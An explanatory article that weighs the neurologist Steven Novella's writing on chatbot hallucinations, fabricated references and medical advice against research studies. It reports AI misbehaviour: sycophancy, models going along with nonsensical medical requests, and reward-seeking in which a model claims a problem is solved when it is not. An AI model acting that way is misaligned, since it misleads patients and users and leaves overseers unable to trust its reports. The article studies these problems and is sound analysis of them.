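# Steven Novella on AI hallucinations and chatbots as sources of information

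## Why does Novella say chatbots make things up?

Steven Novella is a clinical neurologist at the Yale University School of Medicine. He hosts a weekly podcast, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe. He also writes the NeuroLogica Blog and is the founder and editor of Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims. Since early 2023 he has written on both sites about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which he also uses. He is not an AI researcher, and he tells his readers when he is speculating about training methods.

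Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities in training. Developers run it over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and keep adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The trained model writes fluent prose and gets many facts right, but its training text doesn't label statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Developers then train this model, called a base model, further to behave as an assistant.

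A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. Novella attributes hallucinations and related errors to the way models generate text, the text they learn from, and training that rewards pleasing the user.

### Novella's explanation

A model that writes by probability has no built-in step for checking facts. Writing on Science-Based Medicine later in 2023, Novella repeated the comparison of LLMs to a really good auto-complete. He explained that if two things often appear together in print, the model may generate a sentence that links them directly, whether or not a link exists. It can also lay out the form of a scientific reference and fill it in with likely details. After some surnames and initials, the model produces a title. If the title is about headaches, the name of a neurology journal is likely to come next, followed by a year, a volume and a page range.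 The formatting is perfect because it is the most regular part of a reference, and each detail is plausible given what precedes it, even if the paper doesn't exist.

Even when a chatbot invents nothing, it is, as Novella writes on Science-Based Medicine, "just reflecting the weight of information on the internet." In effect, it repeats what most people online say. He thinks this may be fine for simple facts, but he tells readers not to count on a rigorous analysis of controversial topics, where the most common view may not be the best supported.

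Novella also points to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and praise its user at the expense of accuracy. In NeuroLogica Blog's *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful* (2025), he attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. RLHF was meant to make answers relevant and helpful, but people also tend to like hearing that they are right, so it can favor agreement over accuracy. The post discusses a study in which GPT models went along with every medically nonsensical request they were given.

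Novella explained hallucination differently in *How To Keep AIs From Lying* (NeuroLogica Blog, March 24, 2025). Models work by finding patterns, he wrote, and some of those patterns are illusory. The model draws a wrong inference from limited data, which makes a hallucination "the AI version of an optical illusion." He distinguished this from what he called lying, though he apologized for the metaphor. Some training rewards a model whenever a human or automatic grader approves its answer. This steers the model toward the reward rather than the correct answer, and the easiest way to get the reward may be to report that a problem is solved when it is not.

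Much of Novella's explanation was in place by early 2023, when he reported on Science-Based Medicine that people testing ChatGPT on diagnoses and treatment guidelines had found many of its references to be fake. The chatbot seemed to have "reconstructed" plausible evidence. He added that such programs have no understanding, carry forward the biases in their training data, and are not oracles. In spring 2026, several generations of models later, he was still complaining on the same site of "fake but perfectly formatted references."

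Over those years he mostly added points about training and the user. In 2023 he said only that the phrasing of a question tends to bias the answer. By 2026 he was describing models that praise users and reflect their biases back to them. He also softened his position on how models differ from people. When Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on the drug-request study, said that these models do not reason like humans, Novella agreed only partly. He replied that they resemble people in having priorities that compete with accuracy, and he suggested studying their cognitive biases as psychologists study those of humans.

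### A mathematical test of the account

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical theory of the same errors. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. His birthday is in the autumn.

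Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with sorting them into valid statements and errors, in a test where half are valid and half are errors. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a base model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus correction terms that are usually small. So where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, a base model will produce false ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they make errors about birthdays because birthdays don't.

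Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Kalai and colleagues call these singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample lacks. Somebody whose birthday turned up once could easily have been missed. Of the next 1,000 birthday statements from the same source, about 200 will therefore concern people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A base model imitates its source, so it supplies dates for these people just as it does for Einstein. There are 365 dates to choose from, so on average it will get fewer than one of the 200 right, which gives an error rate of about 20% across the 1,000 statements.

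The exact theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, takes off a little:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and ordinary training of a base model keeps it small. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. This assumes the training text has no errors. Real text has many, so the authors expect real error rates to be higher.

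People don't usually talk to base models, though, and later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because of how the field scores models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know."

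OpenAI's comparison of two models shows the effect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

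Kalai and colleagues propose writing such a penalty into the instructions of the main benchmarks. Under these instructions, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and it would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A blind guess at a birthday, which scores slightly better on average than not answering when there is no penalty, would then lose almost nine points on average.

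Novella is right that fluent falsehoods follow from the way developers build these systems. Kalai and colleagues' theory goes further, predicting them even if everything on the internet were true. It gives less support to his comparison with auto-complete. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than from producing one word at a time, which people also do when they speak. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, is closer to Novella and argues that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. The OpenAI figures count against the strong version of that claim, because both models generate text token by token, yet one was wrong nearly three times as often as the other. Something other than next-token prediction made the difference, and the most visible change is how often the model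 declined to answer.

The claim about the weight of the internet describes a base model better than a finished chatbot. Base models repeat errors from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training, including RLHF, has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. So the method Novella blames for flattery has also made models more accurate in some areas. It can have both effects because raters can reward correct answers as well as compliments.

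Novella's comparison to an optical illusion fits some errors well, such as a false link between two things that often appear together, but not the birthday example, where the data contain no pattern to misread. The reward-seeking he described in the same post is closer to what Kalai and colleagues found, because a model that gets credit only for right answers scores best by guessing when it is unsure. Novella classed reward-seeking as lying, a separate problem, but Kalai and colleagues consider it a large part of why hallucinations persist.

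### What web search changes

Many chatbots can now look up documents, often on the web, and base their answers on them, which is called retrieval. The 18% floor applies to a model answering from its training alone. If a search gives the model the page with the birthday, it no longer matters how often the date appeared in training.

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but say it doesn't eliminate them. When a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards guessing. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while a model that spells the word out step by step before answering avoided the error.

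Retrieval also introduces errors from the sources it retrieves. Shao gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The model repeated a false story from a web page rather than inventing one, so Novella's point about the internet applies here too.

### How often chatbots invent references

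References are a convenient test of this because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Walters and Wilder (2023) reported an early test, now dated, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had two versions of ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, then searched databases and websites for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Overall, about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and six in ten of GPT-4's were real and free of substantive errors.

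The fake references looked much as you would expect from Novella's explanation. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which reviews the earlier work, they paired real journal names with articles that do not exist. Of the fake references, 18% had a hyperlink, compared with 5% of the genuine ones.

The more recent *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, Medical Science Monitor, January 2026) compared six set-ups: ChatGPT-4.0, ChatGPT-4.1 with and without web search, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The topics came from 25 ear, nose and throat papers, each with "guideline" in its title and at least 100 citations. The researchers asked every chatbot for references on every topic, in a fresh conversation, on three consecutive days. They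 then checked the resulting 1,947 references against PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

The best performer, ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, got 51% of its references right. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search came second at 41%. Wholly invented references were much rarer than wrong ones, at between 1% and 22% for the ChatGPT versions and between 0% and 26% for Gemini. Typically, the paper was real but some of its details were wrong. Sometimes one digit was off in the DOI, the code that identifies an article, so it led to a different paper. Sometimes the author list included a wrong name that seemed to come from elsewhere on the same web page. The answers also changed a good deal from one day to the next.

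Newer models still fabricate references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references on orthopedic guidelines and found 7% of them fabricated and 49% correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no mistakes. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that 15 of 45 references were untraceable in PubMed, but 45 references from a single output are too few to show that the later model is worse. A benchmark of 13 models and 375,000 citations, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarizes, found rates from 14% to 95%. All of these studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they don't show how often the best models invent references.

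Part of the spread comes from subject matter, as expected from the singleton argument. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models fabricate more where training data are thin, including one analysis of 3,451 citations in which rates exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. By contrast, Shao mentions a rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad consensus. But Pastucha and colleagues looked for fewer errors on more heavily cited papers and found a significant trend only in the oldest ChatGPT version, perhaps because their sample included no obscure papers.

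Web search helped in their comparison but did not eliminate the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that commercial models and research agents still invent citations when they can search the web. Some of these citations reach print, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a count of nearly 300 published papers with at least one.

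### Unreliable or unthinking?

Novella also claims that LLMs "cannot truly think," as he wrote on Science-Based Medicine in 2026, and he tends not to separate this from his claim about their reliability. He says they imitate human thought without sentience or genuine understanding, and that this is why they do worse on realistic cases than on exams.

Whether he is right depends on what understanding is, and specialists disagree about that. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes the researcher Keyon Vafa saying that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean. In the same article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, however, write in *Machine understanding* that language models appear to have some understanding of language.

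Mathematical results from 2026 make Novella's claim hard to defend without qualification. In October, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said it contained a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the constructions her field had been using. If thinking means producing long, original and valid chains of reasoning, LLMs do it, and Novella's statement that they are "not really logic machines" no longer holds. The proof does not settle whether they think in the sense of having experiences or grasping a problem as a person does.

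Moshkovitz also complained that the same paper's citations were "often irrelevant and confusing." A system can settle a famous conjecture and still cite sources badly, because reasoning can't supply missing facts such as a stranger's birthday or the page numbers of an article. Even a genius who guessed strangers' birthdays would be wrong 364 times out of 365. Conversely, a program that understands nothing can avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe one that has a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

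So Novella can be right about reliability even if he is wrong about thinking. Mathematicians have reason to trust the new proofs because many come with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson discussed this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written in November after Anthropic's models had proved the generalized form of that hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. (The title mocks the use of "stochastic parrots" as a dismissive name for LLMs.) He noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up.

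## Can a chatbot be trusted with medical questions?

In early 2023 Novella asked ChatGPT for the current standard of care for cluster headaches, bouts of severe pain on one side of the head. The answer listed preventive drugs such as verapamil, mentioned oxygen and triptans for stopping an attack, and included advice that patients work with their doctors. On Science-Based Medicine, Novella called it "a fine answer" for a patient but not for a practitioner, who needs far more detail. He still wanted programs like ChatGPT in routine medical use "as soon as possible."

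Novella had in mind an expert system, which he defines as software that helps experts do their jobs but does not replace them. About 30,000 medical journals publish several million articles a year, and doctors struggle to keep up. He imagined a version of ChatGPT trained on this literature and on practice guidelines. It would give a short summary, then a detailed answer with links to the original studies, and its developers would keep checking its error rate. He thought ChatGPT would have to change fundamentally before it could do this, because it produced fake references.

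Something close to this now exists. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, an issue of a newsletter for clinicians, that in December 2026 OpenEvidence offered US medical practices a free system that draws on a patient's chart and the institution's own protocols as well as the literature. The company's announcement included no figures on accuracy or patient outcomes.

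Six months after the headache test, Novella discussed a more systematic study in which researchers gave ChatGPT 36 short written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. ChatGPT was 71.7% accurate overall and 76.9% accurate on the final diagnosis, but only 60.3% accurate on the initial differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms before tests narrow it. Novella put this performance at the level of an average new medical graduate. He wrote in Science-Based Medicine that ChatGPT's results "cannot be trusted," but that a clinician could use it as an "idea generator" for diagnoses that might not otherwise come to mind. Doctors can use it this way because they can often recognize and discard a bad suggestion. Patients may not be able to, and for the general public Novella rated ChatGPT about as good as a typical Google search.

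By October 2025 Novella was more concerned with how readily models go along with a request. On NeuroLogica Blog he discussed a study in npj Digital Medicine that tested how five LLMs responded to nonsensical medical requests. One request was for instructions telling patients with a Tylenol allergy to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. The GPT models always complied, and Llama, which its developers had set up not to give medical advice, complied about 42% of the time. When the researchers told models to reject misinformation, or to recall the relevant medical facts before answering, the compliance rate fell to around 6%. Further adjustments got two models to reject 99% to 100% of such requests. Since a reminder was often enough, the main problem was sycophancy rather than missing knowledge.

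Novella welcomed the fix but doubted that anyone could find all the hidden priorities a model might have. He wrote that doctors weigh many things at once. He wouldn't do a brain biopsy to diagnose a mild, untreatable condition, even if it was likely, but he might recommend one for an uncommon condition that is treatable but fatal if left untreated. He expected that building such judgment into an LLM would take long, deliberate work, but he saw no reason developers couldn't eventually do it.

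### How the 2026 study counted failures

In spring 2026, Novella concluded in Science-Based Medicine's *New study on AI clinical decision making* that LLMs were "not even close" to being ready to practice medicine. His main evidence was *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 vignettes, again from the MSD Manual, and collected 16,254 responses. For each case, the models gave a differential diagnosis, then chose tests, then made a final diagnosis and proposed treatment. They also answered some miscellaneous questions. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

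Rao and colleagues summarize each model's results in a PrIME-LLM score. They plot its accuracy on the five kinds of question along the five spokes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area a perfect model would cover. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Because the formula multiplies neighboring accuracies, a single weak area can lower a model's score a lot. A model with 100% on four kinds of question and zero on the fifth would average 80% but score 0.60. Multiplying also makes the scores look lower than plain accuracy, so a model with 88% in every area would score 0.77. The actual scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%.

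The most alarming figure is the failure rate, which exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis in every model but stayed below 40% for final diagnosis. An answer counts as a failure unless it is fully correct. The questions ask for all the options that apply, so missing one condition or including a wrong one is enough to fail. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), a failure rate of about 80%. Accuracy, which allows partial credit, was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. That gap is a real weakness, but the failure rates don't mean that the models miss the right diagnosis four times out of five. Novella's readers could easily think they do, because he quotes the rates without defining failure.

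The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even the newest were about a year old by December 2026, and within each family newer releases generally did better. The researchers also switched off web search and didn't turn on optional reasoning settings, so the models could probably have done better. But the vignettes are public, and the models may have seen them in training.

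Some of the same researchers ran the 36-vignette test in 2023. Overall accuracy seems to have risen a good deal, but differential diagnosis was the weakest area both times. Both results come from much the same team, though, using the same manual.

### Competence, expertise and mastery

Novella, who has taught medicine for 30 years, places LLMs "barely at the competency level" on a scale meant for doctors. Competence means knowing the standard diagnosis and treatment for a straightforward case with sufficient information. Doctors reach it by about the end of their internship, and it covers perhaps 95% of cases. Expertise requires completing a residency and years of practice, and extends to the most complex 5%. Mastery extends to the hardest 0.1%. The rating is Novella's own judgment, because Rao and colleagues did not compare the models with physicians.

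Novella thinks written cases make the models look better than they are. Whoever writes a vignette has already filtered the patient's story and made sure that nothing critical is missing, and may have unconsciously shaped it around the known outcome. Real patients leave things out and mention things that don't matter. He suspects that LLMs would do far worse in a clinic or hospital.

Several tests support him. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, describes one by Hager and colleagues on 2,400 real patient cases. The models had trouble following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results, and the order of the information affected their answers. ICT&health, a health technology site, reports that ten models matched junior medical students but not senior residents or attending physicians. The models tried to explain irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians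 quickly ignore. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) describes an exam in prenatal diagnosis for models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall, the models matched or beat a mid-career physician, but on the case vignettes even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

Other studies contradict him. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a paper in Science in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases. Rao and colleagues also tested o1, but it failed more than 80% of their differential diagnosis questions. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. In the Science paper, o1 was scored on 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine by whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere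 in its list, while Rao and colleagues required the whole list to match the key.

Google's medical model AMIE outperformed board-certified clinicians at listing the correct diagnosis in more than 300 cases of the same kind, according to NEJM Journal Watch, even though it had only the history of the patient's illness and they also had test results. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians also rated AMIE well above other physicians at taking a medical history, a skill Novella expects LLMs to lack.

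These results don't fit his scale. Rare and complicated cases should separate experts from interns, but models have beaten doctors on them by wide margins. A model trained on much of the medical literature may do better with a well-documented rare disease than with a rambling account of a common one, while the reverse is true of many doctors. Novella's point about prepared cases partly explains the results, because doctors had carefully written up the journal cases, but it doesn't explain the emergency department results. He is right that exam scores overstate what LLMs can do in a clinic, but "barely" competent is too harsh a general verdict, even for o1, a model from 2024. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

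### What happens when patients ask

Novella warns the public not to treat a chatbot as a substitute for sound medical advice. The best test of that warning is a randomized study in Nature Medicine by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. The participants chose a course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

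When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose actions about as well as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

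Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and users had trouble telling which ones were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

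Novella's warning holds up, though not mainly for the reason he gives. He blames the models' lack of understanding, but in this study the models did far better alone than with a user. If anything, his comparison with Google was too favorable to chatbots, since people who were free to use a search engine did better at naming conditions than chatbot users. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. When they replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, so a test without real people would have hidden much of the problem.

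BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in BMJ Open. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that the answers could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Answers about vaccines and cancer were the best, and open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The researchers had written the questions to push the models toward misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem.

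The models were old even then. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, a few months before Novella asked about cluster headaches. Yet it did not stand out, since 52% of its answers were problematic, compared with 58% of Grok's and 50% of Meta AI's, according to ScienceAlert.

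Chatbots did somewhat better on questions from patients in a test by Draelos and colleagues, which *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) summarizes. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested newer chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 11 common queries about a wrist injury. As the title indicates, they criticize how the chatbots present information, which matters to patients but is a different problem from wrong advice.

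### Do doctors and chatbots correct each other's errors?

Novella recommends pairing an LLM with a doctor because he thinks their strengths are complementary. The model can search a vast literature and calculate exactly how a test result changes the probability of a diagnosis, while an experienced clinician can fill in what a patient leaves out and consider the case as a whole. He writes that together they can be "a powerful team," always with a human in the loop.

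A chatbot's second opinion helps a doctor most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses the diagnosis in 20% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases, and exactly one will be right in another 32%. The pair then does well if the doctor can tell which of them is right. If both miss the same cases, they will both be wrong in 20% of cases, and the second opinion won't help.

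According to Seugling, a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of canceling out. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) offers some experimental support, describing a study in NEJM AI in which models showed cognitive biases when making clinical recommendations, often more strongly than practicing doctors did. If a model shares a doctor's bias, its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right.

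Doctors also miss chatbot mistakes they might not have made themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Bihorac (2026) describes one of these cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted advice suggested ALS instead and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

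The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show how they would have scored without it. Bihorac also describes an earlier study that did measure clinicians without AI, though the AI it tested was not a chatbot. The 457 US clinicians in that study were 11.3 percentage points less accurate at diagnosis when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked unaided.

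AI usually helps when nobody plants errors. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to epocrates, collaboration improved results when the human was better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it had a median of 76%. Physicians and AI may work better together on treatment decisions. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports that AI improved management decisions in a trial of 92 physicians.

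So Novella is right that AI can improve on a doctor working alone. But if the model diagnoses more accurately than the doctor, accuracy is no longer a good reason to insist on human involvement. In 2023 he gave another reason, that medicine requires judgment about risks, benefits and the goals of care as well as facts. Seugling reports that November 2026 guidance from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, lets AI reconcile medication lists and draft prevention plans for annual wellness visits but requires a clinician to review the work.

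### The effect on doctors' skills

Doctors can only correct a model if they are still good at medicine. Novella takes seriously a worst case described by his colleague Mark Crislip, in which doctors rely on LLMs instead of thinking for themselves and those who train with AI never learn to reason like experts. Novella calls this the medical version of AI slop, the low-quality AI content that people publish in bulk. When he is optimistic, he trusts medical schools to prevent it. His best guess is that AI will widen the existing differences between doctors. Mediocre doctors will approve whatever it suggests and lose what skills they have, while the best will use it to find critical information quickly and fill gaps in their knowledge. He hopes the effect on the average doctor will be positive but doesn't claim to know.

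Early results from education are mixed. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares two studies. In one, working with AI helped learners develop the skills to judge its output critically. In the other, accurate AI output did not improve students' diagnoses, and students who received misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Supervision by experienced clinicians may explain the difference, according to the article. If so, medical schools would have some of the influence Novella hopes they have.

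His forecast is about doctors' abilities rather than the quality of care. A mediocre doctor who approves everything a model suggests may well lose skill, but patients could still benefit if the model diagnoses better than the doctor did. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year, so there is plenty of room for improvement. AI could narrow the gap between doctors in most cases but widen it when the model is wrong, because only doctors who have kept their skills would notice the error.

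## What do unreliable chatbots do to science communication and public information?

Novella uses the term "oracle problem" for people treating a chatbot's output as definitive. In *AI and Pseudoscience*, on Science-Based Medicine, he writes that defenders of pseudoscience increasingly send him chatbot output as evidence. His example is Dana Ullman, an advocate of homeopathy whom the site has criticized many times. Homeopaths treat patients with substances they have diluted repeatedly, typically until none of the original is left.

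Ullman accused the site of censoring him when a comment he posted did not appear. Novella says the comment software had flagged it as spam. In the same emails, Ullman offered what he considered one of the strongest statements in favor of homeopathy, from a 2014 review by Mathie and colleagues. They wrote that four of five earlier reviews of the whole field had concluded, with important caveats, that homeopathy probably differs from placebo. Ullman left out their own conclusion, in which they advised caution because of the "low or unclear overall quality of the evidence."

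Ullman then challenged Novella to debate ChatGPT on how homeopathic "nanodoses" can affect the body. He suggested that Novella prepare by reading three conversations with ChatGPT on Ullman's blog, and asked whether Novella was "AFRAID of ChatGPT."

Novella himself asked ChatGPT whether there was clinical evidence that any specific homeopathic treatment works better than placebo. It replied that some treatments had positive trials, but that none had "convincing, reproducible evidence of efficacy beyond placebo" and the evidence did not support prescribing any of them. He then asked whether any basic science supported biological effects from homeopathic-level nanodoses. ChatGPT answered "yes, but only in a very limited sense." It said that very small numbers of molecules can have effects, but that no convincing science supports homeopathy's core claims, particularly for dilutions beyond about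 12C or 24X.

Each C step dilutes a substance 100 times and each X step 10 times, so the cutoff of 12C or 24X means dilution by a factor of 10²⁴. A mole of table sugar, about 342 grams, contains roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. After a 12C dilution, an equal amount of the product would contain on average 0.6 of a molecule of the original sugar. Many homeopathic products are more dilute than that.

The exchange shows that ChatGPT can give a sound answer about homeopathy when someone asks a neutral question. McGill University published a similar result from a writer who simply asked whether homeopathy worked. But the exchange can't explain why Ullman got answers he liked. Novella supposes that Ullman's prompts and a "rabbit hole of sycophancy" produced them, but he quotes nothing from the three conversations. ChatGPT may have given Ullman careful answers that he read selectively, as he did the 2014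 review. A selective reader could quote only "the short answer is yes" and leave out the rest of the answer.

To test how framing affects a chatbot's answers, someone would have to ask the same chatbot the same question with different framings. DC Science's *Artificial intelligence is surprisingly good at detecting quackery* (2024) describes an informal attempt at something similar. After a few more prompts, the AI moved close to the blogger's own view of a problem, and the blogger concluded that "with helpful prompts, AI can be led to almost any conclusion you wish."

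Novella also says that 43–48% of Google searches trigger an AI summary, that AI chat tools handle over half of search volume, and that 37% of users begin a search with an AI tool. He cites no source for these figures, and the last two are hard to reconcile. If that 37% used AI for every search and nobody else used it, they would have to search 1.7 times as often as other people to make up half the volume. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported in May that few people were using chatbots for news, but Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The audience for AI answers is large, but Novella's figures are not a reliable measure of its size.

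### Do chatbots reinforce their users' beliefs?

In March 2026, Science published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a large test of Novella's claim that chatbots reflect users' biases back to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were ordinary requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had voted that all of these posters were. The remaining 6,560 described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers then used a separate language model to classify whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

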